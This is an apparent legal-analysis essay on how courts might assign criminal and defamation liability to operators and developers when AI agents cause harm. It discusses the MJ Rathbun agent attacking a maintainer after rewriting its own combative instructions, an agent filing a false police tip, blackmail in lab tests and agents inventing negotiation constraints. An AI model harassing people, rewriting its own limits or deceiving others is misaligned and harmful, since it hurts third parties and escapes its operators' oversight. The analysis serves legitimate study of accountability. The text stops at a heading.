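An operator who wrote "Don't stand down" knew the agent had that instruction each time they left it to respond on its own. If the agent added the line itself and the operator never looked, the operator didn't know about it, and it would be hard to prove that they consciously disregarded a risk it created.

MJ Rathbun's operator claims to be closer to the second position and blames "configuration drift" for the changes. A commenter on Hacker News thought it strange to run a social experiment without tracking changes to the model's configuration. That is a fair criticism of the operator's lack of care, but it isn't evidence of malice.

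Even if the agent rewrote its own instructions, that does not clear the operator, because someone let it do so. The published file ends with a note to the agent that the text is "yours to evolve". Letting a program with a public blog rewrite its own instructions creates a risk, but the risk is vague, so it supports a finding of negligence more easily than one of recklessness.

The file also included an instruction for the agent to tell the user about any change. If the agent reported that it had added a line about not standing down, and the operator replied "respond how you want", the operator would be in almost the same position as the line's author. The full messages would probably show whether this happened.

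### What a careful operator would have done

Ignorance is not in itself a defence to negligence, but *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* names predictability and the lack of clear standards of care as major obstacles to proving criminal negligence with AI. Krook also doubts that users can foresee everything an agent will do over hundreds of decisions, but accepts that they can foresee some of it. For example, a user can foresee that an agent told to send an email will write one. By the same logic, an operator can foresee that an agent told to document its dealings with maintainers will make statements about them.

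The operator could easily have taken reasonable precautions, such as requiring approval for posts that named anyone, banning posts about individuals altogether, or keeping dated copies of the personality file and reading the changes. A person able to run an agent on a virtual machine with its own accounts could have done any of these. *When AI Speaks for Itself*, a commentary on defamation risk by the law firm Bennett Jones, draws on the incident to warn that a lack of human oversight may expose those responsible for an AI system to legal risk.

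A civil court could well find the operator careless. The gross deviation that the Code requires is harder to prove, because a jury might think that a hobbyist who left a coding agent unattended was foolish but not criminal. In *Generative AI and criminal law*, Panattoni (2025) distinguishes malicious interactions with AI, which are designed to cause harm, from dangerous ones, which are lawful but can still cause it. In dangerous interactions, people are to blame if they fail to use the available means of avoiding harm, and Panattoni worries that a desire for security will stretch criminal law too far. That worry is reasonable here, because there was no settled rule about which precautions hobbyists should take.

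### After the operator found out

Once the operator knew about the attack, they had the specific warning they had lacked before. They told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running. If it had attacked a second maintainer during the next six days, the operator could hardly have denied knowing the risk, and one vague reprimand would have been a poor precaution. But the agent attacked nobody else, so there was no second attack for which the operator could be found reckless. The offence of reckless endangerment, which Moriarty discusses as a way to deal with people who contribute to harm without intending it, would not help, because in the Model Penal Code it covers danger of death or serious injury, not damage to a reputation.

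The post also stayed online. The operator had access to the blog and could probably have removed it, but the Code's limits on punishing a failure to act would apply. Krook notes that the common law is also reluctant to punish omissions, but can do so when someone has the power to control an offender and stays passive, as in *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), which concerned a man in the passenger seat of a car. Krook argues that a developer is not in that position when somebody else prompts its model. An operator is much closer to it, but an agent, unlike the driver in that case, can't commit an offence.

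*R v Miller* (1983) is a better fit in English law. A man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created a danger and, once aware of it, did nothing about it. A court could reason the same way about an operator who discovers that people are reading their agent's false accusations and leaves them up. The prosecution would still need an offence that covers continued publication, and would have to prove whatever state of mind that offence requires. If it could do so, leaving the accusations up could be a separate wrong, committed more knowingly than the original publication.

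### The machine as an innocent tool

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three models for dealing with crimes that involve AI. One, perpetration via another, treats the machine as a tool and holds the person using it responsible. In *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, Hallevy compares robots used this way to screwdrivers, cars and telephones.

The model resembles innocent agency, the doctrine that someone who uses a blameless person to commit a crime is guilty as the perpetrator. Krook's example is the sixteenth-century case of *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not because she did not know about the poison.

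An operator who orders an agent to write a libel is in much the same position as Saunders. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* considers the innocent agency model probably unsuitable when an AI system acts on its own accumulated experience, or commits an offence that its software was not designed to commit. That is right for offences that require intent, but too broad as a general rule. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of another*, a person is liable for causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act if they have the state of mind that the offence requires. The official commentary explains that recklessly or negligently causing the conduct is enough if the offence itself requires only recklessness or negligence. Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability* reproduces a nearly identical rule from the Model Penal Code. Innocent agency can therefore apply to a human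 who wanted no crime, but the prosecution must still prove the level of fault that the offence requires.

The word "person" is an obstacle because the Code's definition mentions human beings, corporations and associations, but not software. A prosecutor may not need the doctrine, though. If the agent is only a tool, the operator acted through it, and the question becomes whether the operator caused this particular post. Moriarty explains that courts tend to treat a second person's reckless or negligent act as breaking the chain of causation when it comes between a defendant and the harm. The law does not treat an agent as making culpable choices, so its operator has a weaker claim to that defence.

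### Natural and probable consequences

Under Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model, people are liable for offences that follow naturally and probably from their conduct. *Killer cars* (Feldman, 2019) summarises this as prosecuting whoever should have foreseen the result of their actions or inaction. The model seems well suited to an operator who wanted no crime.

Bar News explains that the model assumes programmers or users are deeply involved in the AI system's daily activities. MJ Rathbun's operator described their involvement as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". The less operators supervise an agent, the less well the model fits them, which is odd because the lack of supervision is what they did wrong.

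The idea works best when somebody planned one crime and a different one resulted, as when an operator orders a threatening message and the agent adds a false accusation of bribery. Krook, citing *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), suggests that users should be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. *Chan Wing-siu* is no longer good law in England, because the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foresight is only evidence of intention. An operator who planned no crime would be even harder to hold liable on this basis. Applied to MJ Rathbun, the model adds little to ordinary negligence, and it works only for offences that require no more than negligence.

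### Prosecuting the machine

Under Hallevy's direct liability model, the AI system itself is the defendant, which is impossible while agents have no legal personality. In the preface to a later book, Hallevy wrote that perhaps machines should not be criminally liable yet, but that such liability was "inevitable" unless the basic definitions of criminal law changed. The Model Penal Code makes that inevitability doubtful, because it already defines an act as a bodily movement.

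Krook objects on practical grounds that if a court bans one copy of an agent, its user can start another, and if it bans the whole model, it punishes copies that did nothing wrong. The Max Planck Institute's *AI crime* project proposes a new category between person and thing for agents whose conduct would be criminal if a human with the required state of mind had done it. Such a category might give courts a way to deal with the agent, but it would not show what MJ Rathbun's operator knew.

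### Hobbyists and companies

When the operator is a hobbyist working alone, a court needs to examine only that person's state of mind to judge the operator's. In a company, one employee may have written the personality file, another chosen the agent's tools and a third received the complaints, without any of them knowing enough to be reckless. Krook notes that UK law has dealt with this by looking mainly to the senior people who represent the company's "controlling mind and will". Employers can also be liable for what their staff do under separate rules.

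Company policies can make recklessness easier to prove. Suppose a firm requires approval for any post that names an individual, and a manager who knows the reason for this rule turns it off to meet a deadline. The policy shows that the firm had identified the risk, and the manager's decision looks like conscious disregard. A hobbyist rarely leaves evidence like that. A policy that staff follow is also good evidence of care, so companies would be unwise to avoid writing policies. Just Security suggests codes of conduct for AI agents, with clear limits on what they may decide and oversight that catches problems promptly.

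The Code compares defendants with a reasonable person in their "situation", so nobody would expect a hobbyist to have a compliance department. But it is reasonable to expect an operator who gives an agent a public blog to read the blog.

Blame inside a company may also fall on the wrong person. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that this may be the nearest human, however little control that person had. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company and charged the safety driver. According to Just Security, the driver had been distracted by a streaming device. An employee assigned to watch 200 agents at once could be in a similar position.

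### What each fact could support

No court has ruled on the MJ Rathbun case. The table is an analysis of the highest level of mens rea that each fact could support if a prosecutor proved it. The operator denies the possibilities in the last two rows.

| Fact | Highest level | What it would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to fix bugs and blog about its dealings | Negligence | A reasonable person would have seen the risk of harmful posts and checked them |
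| Wrote the combative lines in the personality file | Recklessness | The operator realised they could lead to attacks on people |
| Let the agent rewrite the file and never checked it | Negligence | Recklessness becomes possible if the agent reported the changes |
| Replied "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me" | Recklessness | The operator already knew that the agent's replies could be seriously harmful |
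| Did not read the post before publication | Negligence | Wilful blindness would require belief that an attack was likely and a deliberate step to avoid confirming it |
| Left the agent running for six days after the attack | Recklessness | Applies only to later harm, and the agent attacked nobody else |
| Left the post online after learning what it said | Knowledge | An offence or legal duty must cover continued publication, and knowledge of falsity needs separate proof |
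| Read the draft and approved it | Knowledge, or purpose if the operator wanted the harm | Logs or messages showing the approval |
| Ordered the attack | Purpose | Logs or messages showing the order |

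## Judging the developer's state of mind

A developer usually knows far more than an operator about how its model tends to behave, but far less about what a particular agent is doing. Nothing published suggests that any developer wanted an agent to attack Scott Shambaugh or mislead the Philadelphia police. A developer is more likely to have been reckless or negligent. Most developers are companies, so a court must first decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

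### One officer or many employees

Courts have traditionally looked for a guilty individual and treated that person's state of mind as the company's. English courts have mostly looked to senior people. American federal courts look further down the hierarchy, and since a 1909 Supreme Court decision, a company can be guilty because of what an employee did and intended while working for it.

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant (2024), in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, compares the search for a person whose state of mind counts as the company's to a game of "Where's Wally". The search works for small family firms, but in a complex business there may be no such person. At an AI company, the researcher who saw a model write threats may have had no say in its release, and the executive who approved the release may never have read the researcher's results.

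American courts have sometimes dealt with this problem by combining what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports the law required. A federal appeals court approved an instruction that let jurors combine the employees' knowledge. *Operational Agency* quotes the court's reason, that "Corporations compartmentalize knowledge". Without a rule like this, a company could protect itself by limiting what each employee knew.

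Other courts distrust pooling employees' knowledge in this way. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, a different appeals court rejected a similar jury instruction because jurors could have found a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge. Suppose one employee of a developer knows that a model sometimes invents accusations about people who refuse its requests, and another knows that a customer publishes the model's output unread. Together they know enough to see that the customer may be publishing false accusations. But if the two have never spoken, nobody has noticed the risk, and it is hard to say that anyone consciously disregarded it. Pooling is more convincing as proof that a company had certain facts than as proof that it was reckless.

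### What a company's systems reveal

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, sets out an alternative called "systems intentionality", which does not require a guilty individual. Bant argues that a company reveals its state of mind and puts it into effect through the systems, policies and practices it uses.

Bant gives the example of a cook following a cake recipe. The cook evidently means to bake a cake, even if a food processor does the mixing, or a helper does it while hoping the cake will fail. If pancakes come out instead, the cook can try to show that something went wrong, but that claim stops being believable if it happens every time and the cook never changes the recipe. Bant would likewise make a company prove that a result of its system was an accident.

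A company that runs a system shows a general intention for it to do what it does. Whether the company also intended a particular result depends on the system's features, including its default settings and the steps it leaves out. Bant would also presume that a company knows the features its system needs to work.

The approach gained judicial support in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online courses funded by government loans and hired recruiters on commission, some of whom misled students or offered them free laptops. The College had checks to catch students who were unsuitable or did not understand the debt, and about half of the recruited students withdrew before the date when it could claim its fees. It then removed the checks. According to Bant, the College's income from the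 loan scheme rose from A$326,125 in August 2015 to about A$18.9 million that December. The College argued that it had never intended the recruiters' misconduct, but every judge found that it had acted unconscionably.

The judges gave different reasons. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, reads Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting Gordon's reasoning, and Justice Edelman as developing a related version in which knowledge can be "implicit in a system". On that reading, four of the seven judges accepted some form of the idea. Bant more cautiously calls the support from Steward and Beech-Jones arguable.

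Edelman also referred to systems built with the authority of the senior people who control a company, whereas Gordon accepted that a system can grow out of everyday practice. The difference would matter if a developer's staff routinely released models with unresolved test failures and no executive had approved the practice. Bant prefers Gordon's broader version because Edelman's would let a company argue in its defence that its leaders did not know about such a practice.

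It is too early to treat this as a general rule for crimes, because the case concerned civil penalties under a consumer statute. Bant (2024), in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, suggests that the judges' reasoning arguably extends across civil and criminal law, but Bant devised the theory and elsewhere accepts that the court only partly endorsed it. Cheong argues that English courts are already moving in this direction when they decide what duties parent companies owe. Those are negligence cases, though, so they don't show that an English court would find knowledge or intention in a system.

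The College's case would fit a developer that installed a filter to stop its model from making accusations about real people, then removed it because customers complained. The developer would know what the filter was for. The case fits less well if the behaviour emerged in training and nobody removed a filter. A coding model can work without attacking maintainers, so a court could not presume that its developer knew it would attack them. But if the developer saw such attacks in one version after another and did nothing, it would start to look like the cook who keeps making pancakes.

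### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two computer programs make a contract. The software of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, failed in 2017, and as a result a trading program belonging to B2C2 sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. That defence required B2C2 to have known of the mistake, but no human at B2C2 had been watching.

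The court therefore looked at the person who had written B2C2's program. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the program could act only within limits the programmer had set. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the programmer testified that the program's upper and lower prices were mainly meant to protect B2C2 from bad trades, though he had not ruled out trades at those prices. The courts found that he neither knew nor should have known that the other side would be mistaken, and B2C2 won. Lord Mance, one of the five appeal judges, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

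In *Quoine*, the appeal court considered what the programmer knew up to the moment of the contract, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. The trial court had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the program, and the case is often summarised that way. *Algorithmic Contracts* describes the two resulting routes to liability. A programmer may design the program to exploit other people's mistakes, or the programmer or user may learn later that someone could be mistaken and let the program run to take advantage.

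The first route depends on a program that does what its author wrote. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains that a deterministic algorithm follows fixed rules, so it always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers choose a language model's training data and the method for rewarding good answers, and the model's responses result from that process. They do not write a rule telling it when to criticise a maintainer. Gervais and Nay describe such models as "grown" rather than built. Knowing what the engineers hoped for when they started training would reveal little about what the model would write a year later.

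A developer's training choices can sometimes show its intent. If it trains a model on thousands of examples of ruining critics' reputations, those examples are good evidence of what it wanted. For ordinary models, what the developer learns after training is more useful evidence, because developers keep testing and many can change or withdraw a model that runs on their own servers. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download has much less control, so what it learns later is weaker evidence of what it chose. The developer must also have learned something fairly specific, and knowing that a model sometimes writes false accusations is much less specific than knowing that it is about to publish one.

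### Operational Agency: evidence from the agent's design

*Operational Agency* proposes a way for courts to use an AI system's design as evidence of human fault, without making the system a defendant. A court would examine three of the system's characteristics, or "pillars", and draw conclusions from each about the people and companies behind it.

The proposal uses goal-directedness as a substitute for intent. A system's goals, which the proposal compares to a company's written policies, can be found in the reward function (the rule that scores a model's behaviour during training), the objective the system pursues, and the data used to adapt it. A reward for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe. A goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence, because harm is foreseeable but not the aim.

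The proposal uses predictive processing as a proxy for foresight and safety architecture as a proxy for care. If a system's logs contained a warning that an action was probably unlawful, the developer could not credibly call the result unforeseeable. To judge care, the proposal uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

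These findings go into a diagram that links people, companies and AI systems with arrows, each given a weight such as heavy, moderate or light. In the main example, a user asks for a report on market trends from an agent called CreatorBot, which launches other agents that copy protected material. The developer's arrow is heavy because the developer had rewarded fast data collection, ignored logged warnings and installed a weak blocklist. The user's arrow is light, but it would be heavy if the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

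The example is easy to judge because the imaginary developer left damning evidence. A general-purpose model's reward function seldom includes the harm explicitly, and an agent's immediate goal usually comes from its operator. If MJ Rathbun attacked a maintainer to get code accepted, the attack shows how the agent pursued its operator's goal. Treating that goal as the developer's intent would assume what a court needs to establish.

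The foresight pillar also goes too far in suggesting that a model's training data contains "embedded knowledge" of risks, which courts could hold against the developer. The training data of a large model includes a good part of the internet, so nearly every developer would count as knowing about nearly every risk. At most, this is constructive knowledge, which is what the law says someone should have known. It helps to prove negligence but does little to prove an offence that requires actual knowledge. The diagram is still a sensible way to keep track of several parties, as long as readers don't treat its weights as measurements.

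### The Phantom Agent: three separate questions

Gervais and Nay argue that courts, which already infer and impute intent, can give legal effect to an agent's purposeful conduct without deciding whether it has a mind. They separate three layers that arguments about AI often run together:

- **Status** concerns who can have rights and duties. Gervais and Nay would leave AI systems without legal personality.
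- **Attribution** concerns whose conduct and intent the law treats the agent's behaviour as being. In their words, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target."
- **Governance** concerns practical arrangements for managing risk and paying for harm, such as regulation and insurance.

One proposal uses five factors to decide when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional. These are how far the agent chose its own methods, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky its setting was. The answer can differ between areas of law, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a prosecution.

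Two experiments support the factors. In the first, an agent had to build a working server while the researchers introduced failures such as missing files and wrong permissions. It sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences and invented budget limits and cost constraints. The second result is more relevant to unrequested content, since nobody had told the agents to deceive each other. But bluffing about a budget is normal in human negotiations, and a developer who expects an agent to do that would not necessarily expect it to make a false accusation of corruption.

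Gervais and Nay can treat an agent's conduct as intentional without effectively making it a person, because they keep liability with humans and companies and give the agent no right to own property or sue. The problem of choosing the right human or company remains. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controls, with developers answering for training and deployers for context and safeguards. MJ Rathbun's attack probably depended on what both parties controlled, and the five factors provide no way to work out each party's share.

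The factor about unexplained behaviour is the weakest. Gervais and Nay argue that courts could draw conclusions against a defendant who controls a system and can't explain it. That may be fair in a civil claim where the defendant kept poor records, but in a criminal case it would treat missing evidence as evidence of guilt. Gervais and Nay do want criminal law to remain a backstop, mainly for people who knowingly deploy systems that expose others to serious danger. In a law firm's commentary, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) recommend using the factors to organise a case but point out that they are not yet elements of a recognised legal test.

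### Applying both proposals to the Philadelphia tip

The false homicide tip should be the simplest case for either proposal, because Anthropic was both developer and operator.

The agent's goal was to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Under *Operational Agency*, that is poor evidence of an intent to deceive the police, since the goal involves making things up but not deceiving them. Foresight is also hard to show, because Anthropic has not published any log entry with a warning that the form would reach detectives. The case for a lack of care is stronger, because blocking submissions, or sending them to a copy of the page, would probably have taken little money or effort. Anthropic added a validation step afterwards, but American courts generally don't allow later improvements as proof of earlier negligence, so a claimant would need other evidence that the precaution was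 reasonable.

Under Gervais and Nay's approach, a civil court could easily attribute the model's conduct to Anthropic. The factors are mixed. The agent chose the false story itself, and the police would have relied on it if they had read it, but filling in one open form shows little persistence. A prosecutor would still have to prove whatever state of mind the offence of false reporting required. Under either proposal, there would still be no employee who knew about the statement.

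Under Bant's theory, a system that has an agent invent tasks and submit forms arguably shows an intention to send invented entries to real organisations, and Anthropic would have to prove otherwise. Whether it also shows an intention to send a false witness statement depends on how specifically a court describes the system. The comparison with Captain Cook College favours Anthropic, because Anthropic failed to include a safeguard rather than removing one and had nothing to gain from a false tip.

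When the developer and the operator are the same company, it is therefore clear who should answer for the tip, but the company's state of mind is nearly as uncertain as before. It is easier to combine what different employees knew. If one employee knew that the test could submit forms and another knew that the random pages included police websites, they would at least work for the same company. Anthropic hasn't said who knew what.

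### Do safety tests prove that a developer knew?

Anthropic published its blackmail experiments in June 2025, so after that date it could hardly deny knowing that models, including its own, can write threats to achieve a goal. *Operational Agency* would treat results like these as courts treat a manufacturer's internal safety studies. Its examples include the memos in which Ford weighed the costs and benefits of making the Pinto's fuel system safer.

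A test result is limited evidence of a developer's state of mind in a particular incident. A prosecutor would need to show that the people responsible for a release knew the result, that the test involved a similar model and harm, and that the result applied outside the laboratory. Even then, awareness that harm was possible fits recklessness better than knowledge, and it amounts to recklessness only if taking the risk was unjustifiable. A developer that found blackmail in a test has a good answer to a charge of recklessness if it retrained the model and warned its customers, but not if it released the model unchanged to meet a deadline.

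Judging developers by what they knew could punish the careful ones, because a developer's tests can prove that it knew of a risk, while a rival that never tested may look innocent. Civil law partly corrects for this, since a developer that stays ignorant can still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court found tugboat owners at fault for lacking radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. *Operational Agency* cites the case and argues that failing to test a model for ways around its safeguards would be strong evidence of carelessness.

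The correction works less well for offences that require awareness. Gervais and Nay suggest that deliberately declining to test a system in a high-risk setting could count as wilful blindness. That is hard to reconcile with *Global-Tech*, which required more than indifference to a risk. A developer that cancels a test because early results look alarming might be wilfully blind, but one that skips tests because they are expensive is only indifferent.

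Keeping test results secret would protect a developer less than it hopes, since claimants can often obtain internal documents during a lawsuit. Publishing them also makes it harder for competitors and operators to claim they didn't know about the risk. The more worrying incentive is to avoid testing at all. Courts could weaken that incentive by giving as much weight to what a developer did about a bad result as to the fact that it had one.

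### Why suppliers are rarely accomplices

A prosecutor or claimant might instead argue that a developer helped someone else do wrong by supplying the model. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the group. The companies knew its supporters used their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated those users like any others and had no meaningful connection to the attack. Aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and failing to remove the group's supporters was not enough.

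The Court reasoned similarly in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), when it rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided dealers' illegal sales. In March 2026 it went further for copyright in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers it knew were copying music illegally, and a jury had awarded a billion dollars. Crouch (2026) reports in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* that the Court reversed, with seven justices joining the main opinion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a supplier is now liable only if it intended the infringement, and a claimant can prove that intent only by showing that the supplier encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

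Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but would have kept a broader rule. The law firm Procopio explains that, on this view, a court could infer intent when a supplier's knowledge is specific enough and its help culpable enough. Sotomayor warned that the majority's rule gives suppliers less reason to install safeguards. The same concern applies to AI developers, although *Cox* covers only copyright.

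These decisions make it very hard to treat a developer as an accomplice merely because it knows that some people misuse its model. That would change if the developer learned that a particular customer was using agents to defame people, then helped that customer make the posts more convincing. It could also change if the developer sold a model specially trained for harassment.

It is also harder to argue that the developer assisted someone else's wrongdoing when nobody asked for the content. An agent can't commit an offence, as Twitter's users and Cox's customers could, so if the operator had no guilty mind, there may be no wrongdoer for the developer to assist. But the developer seems more closely involved than Cox, which only carried other people's files, because the developer's model generated the harmful words. A claimant would therefore do better to argue that the developer was itself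 at fault in how it trained, tested or released the model.

### Knowledge divided between developers

Because MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models, one company's model may have read Shambaugh's rejection, another's may have researched him, and a third's may have written the attack. Without full logs, outsiders can't tell which model did what.

Each company whose model the agent used probably received the personality file, including the instruction not to stand down, and some of the agent's recent history, though not the full record. But companies process huge numbers of such calls automatically, and probably no employee read these, so receiving the text doesn't show that a company knew what it said. If an automated filter had flagged the draft and nobody looked, *Operational Agency* would treat the flag as evidence of foreseeability, but an offence requiring actual knowledge would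 need more evidence than the flag.

Pooling knowledge doesn't solve this problem, because *Bank of New England* combined what one company's employees knew, not what rival companies knew. Bant's theory can cover several companies that run a coordinated system, such as a parent and its subsidiaries. Model developers that serve the same hobbyist have no shared plan, and only the hobbyist chose to combine their models. Each developer could test its own model but couldn't have tested the combination without knowing it existed.

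## Defamation: what must be proved and against whom

In the United States, a private individual defamed by an AI agent can usually win a claim by proving negligence, without showing that anybody knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. A public figure must prove that knowledge or recklessness, which is known as actual malice. An operator's carelessness could therefore be enough for a private individual's claim but not for a public figure's, even if the published words were the same.

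### The elements of a claim

State laws differ in detail, but a claimant generally has to prove that a damaging statement of fact about them was false, that the defendant published it, that the defendant was at fault, and that it caused harm. Showing the statement to one other person counts as publishing it.

Calling a maintainer a coward is an opinion, which is neither true nor false, but saying the maintainer takes bribes is a factual claim. Adding "in my opinion" to the bribery claim wouldn't protect the speaker, because the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can imply a false factual claim.

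Many states presume harm from the most serious accusations, such as that someone committed a serious crime. Tennessee does not, but its courts accept evidence of humiliation or emotional distress even if there was no financial loss.

The fault rules come from the constitutional protection of free speech. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) requires public officials to prove actual malice, and later decisions extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is true, and it does not require spite. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a publisher is reckless only if they actually had serious doubts about the truth. A publisher who doesn't check a story because they never doubted it may be careless, but does not act with actual malice. The claimant must prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher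 standard than the usual civil one.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) allows states to set a standard lower than actual malice for claims by private individuals, as long as they require some fault. Most states have chosen negligence. If the statement concerns a public matter, however, a private claimant must prove actual malice to recover punitive damages, or to recover any damages without proof of harm.

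### Whose mind counts when a machine wrote the words

A 2023 version of ChatGPT falsely stated that a court had found Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, liable for misappropriating trade secrets. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) suggests that the model linked him with misappropriation because he writes academic articles about trade secrets. Nobody at OpenAI had believed, doubted or even thought of the claim before the model produced it.

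When the defendant is an organisation, the claimant has to show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's files contained articles showing that parts of an advertisement were wrong, but the staff who accepted it hadn't looked at them. The Court held that the files did not prove actual malice. The rule in *Bank of New England*, which let jurors combine what different employees knew, is therefore of little use to a public figure who sues for defamation.

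It isn't obvious which people are responsible for a generated statement. The engineers who trained the model never saw the statement, and the staff who handle complaints may see it only after it is published. Several lawsuits over chatbots and AI search summaries have raised this problem, though none has settled it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that ChatGPT wrongly described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. The supposed victim was a gun-rights organisation, according to the ABA Journal, and the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT's information might be incorrect.

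A Georgia judge ended the case without a trial in May 2025, holding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists other grounds. Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and admitted that the output had done him no damage. He had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages.

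Walters argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice because it knew ChatGPT could "hallucinate", meaning produce convincing falsehoods, but marketed it as a research tool. The judge rightly looked for evidence about this particular output, and found none that anyone at OpenAI could have known it would probably be false. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the decision as implying that efforts to reduce hallucinations always rule out actual malice. That rule would go too far, because a company could work hard to reduce its overall error rate while knowingly leaving one false accusation uncorrected.

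### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, has much better evidence of harm. It sued Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. According to the complaint, an overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River, and none of the sources it linked to reported such a lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes a customer who allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the claims. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated total damages of $110 million to $210 million.

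Eugene Volokh, the law professor who founded the blog, considers this case much stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of financial loss. If the court agrees that Wolf River is a private claimant, the company can win without proving that a Google employee doubted the overview. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not consider whether Google was at fault.

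### Starbuck v. Google and the chatbot's confession

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools produced between August and October 2025. They included false claims that multiple women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true. For now, both sides accept that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice.

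Part of Starbuck's evidence is a set of responses that he alleges came from the chatbot. They described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and reported that the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe these responses while arguing that the chatbot routinely misrepresented the truth about him. Google also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced them.

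On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. A claim in Delaware needs only to be possible at this stage, not probable (Adams, 2026). Adams found it possible that the tool could examine its own design and had described it accurately, and left the question until each side has had to disclose evidence.

That may be a fair application of a very permissive rule, but the confession is poor evidence of what anyone at Google wanted. A language model does not normally have access to its developers' meetings and emails, and it can invent a confession as easily as a criminal record. Volokh had already dismissed such statements as red herrings in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), doubting that they are admissions or even evidence of the facts. Another company's chatbot also made the same false claim about the Capitol riot, which suggests a simpler explanation than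 a plot at Google. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had previously sued Meta over its chatbot's version of the claim and later dropped the case.

Adams also counted the AI's alleged invention of sources in Starbuck's favour, because courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice. That inference makes sense for a human writer, who must know about a source they invented, but not for a company whose employees neither invented the source nor knew about it.

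Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice in the people at Google who were responsible for the statements. Adams did not decide who they are, and would not rule out the legal department because running such a tool is "certainly a team effort". The legal department matters to Starbuck's case because it received his complaints.

### Why notice of a falsehood matters

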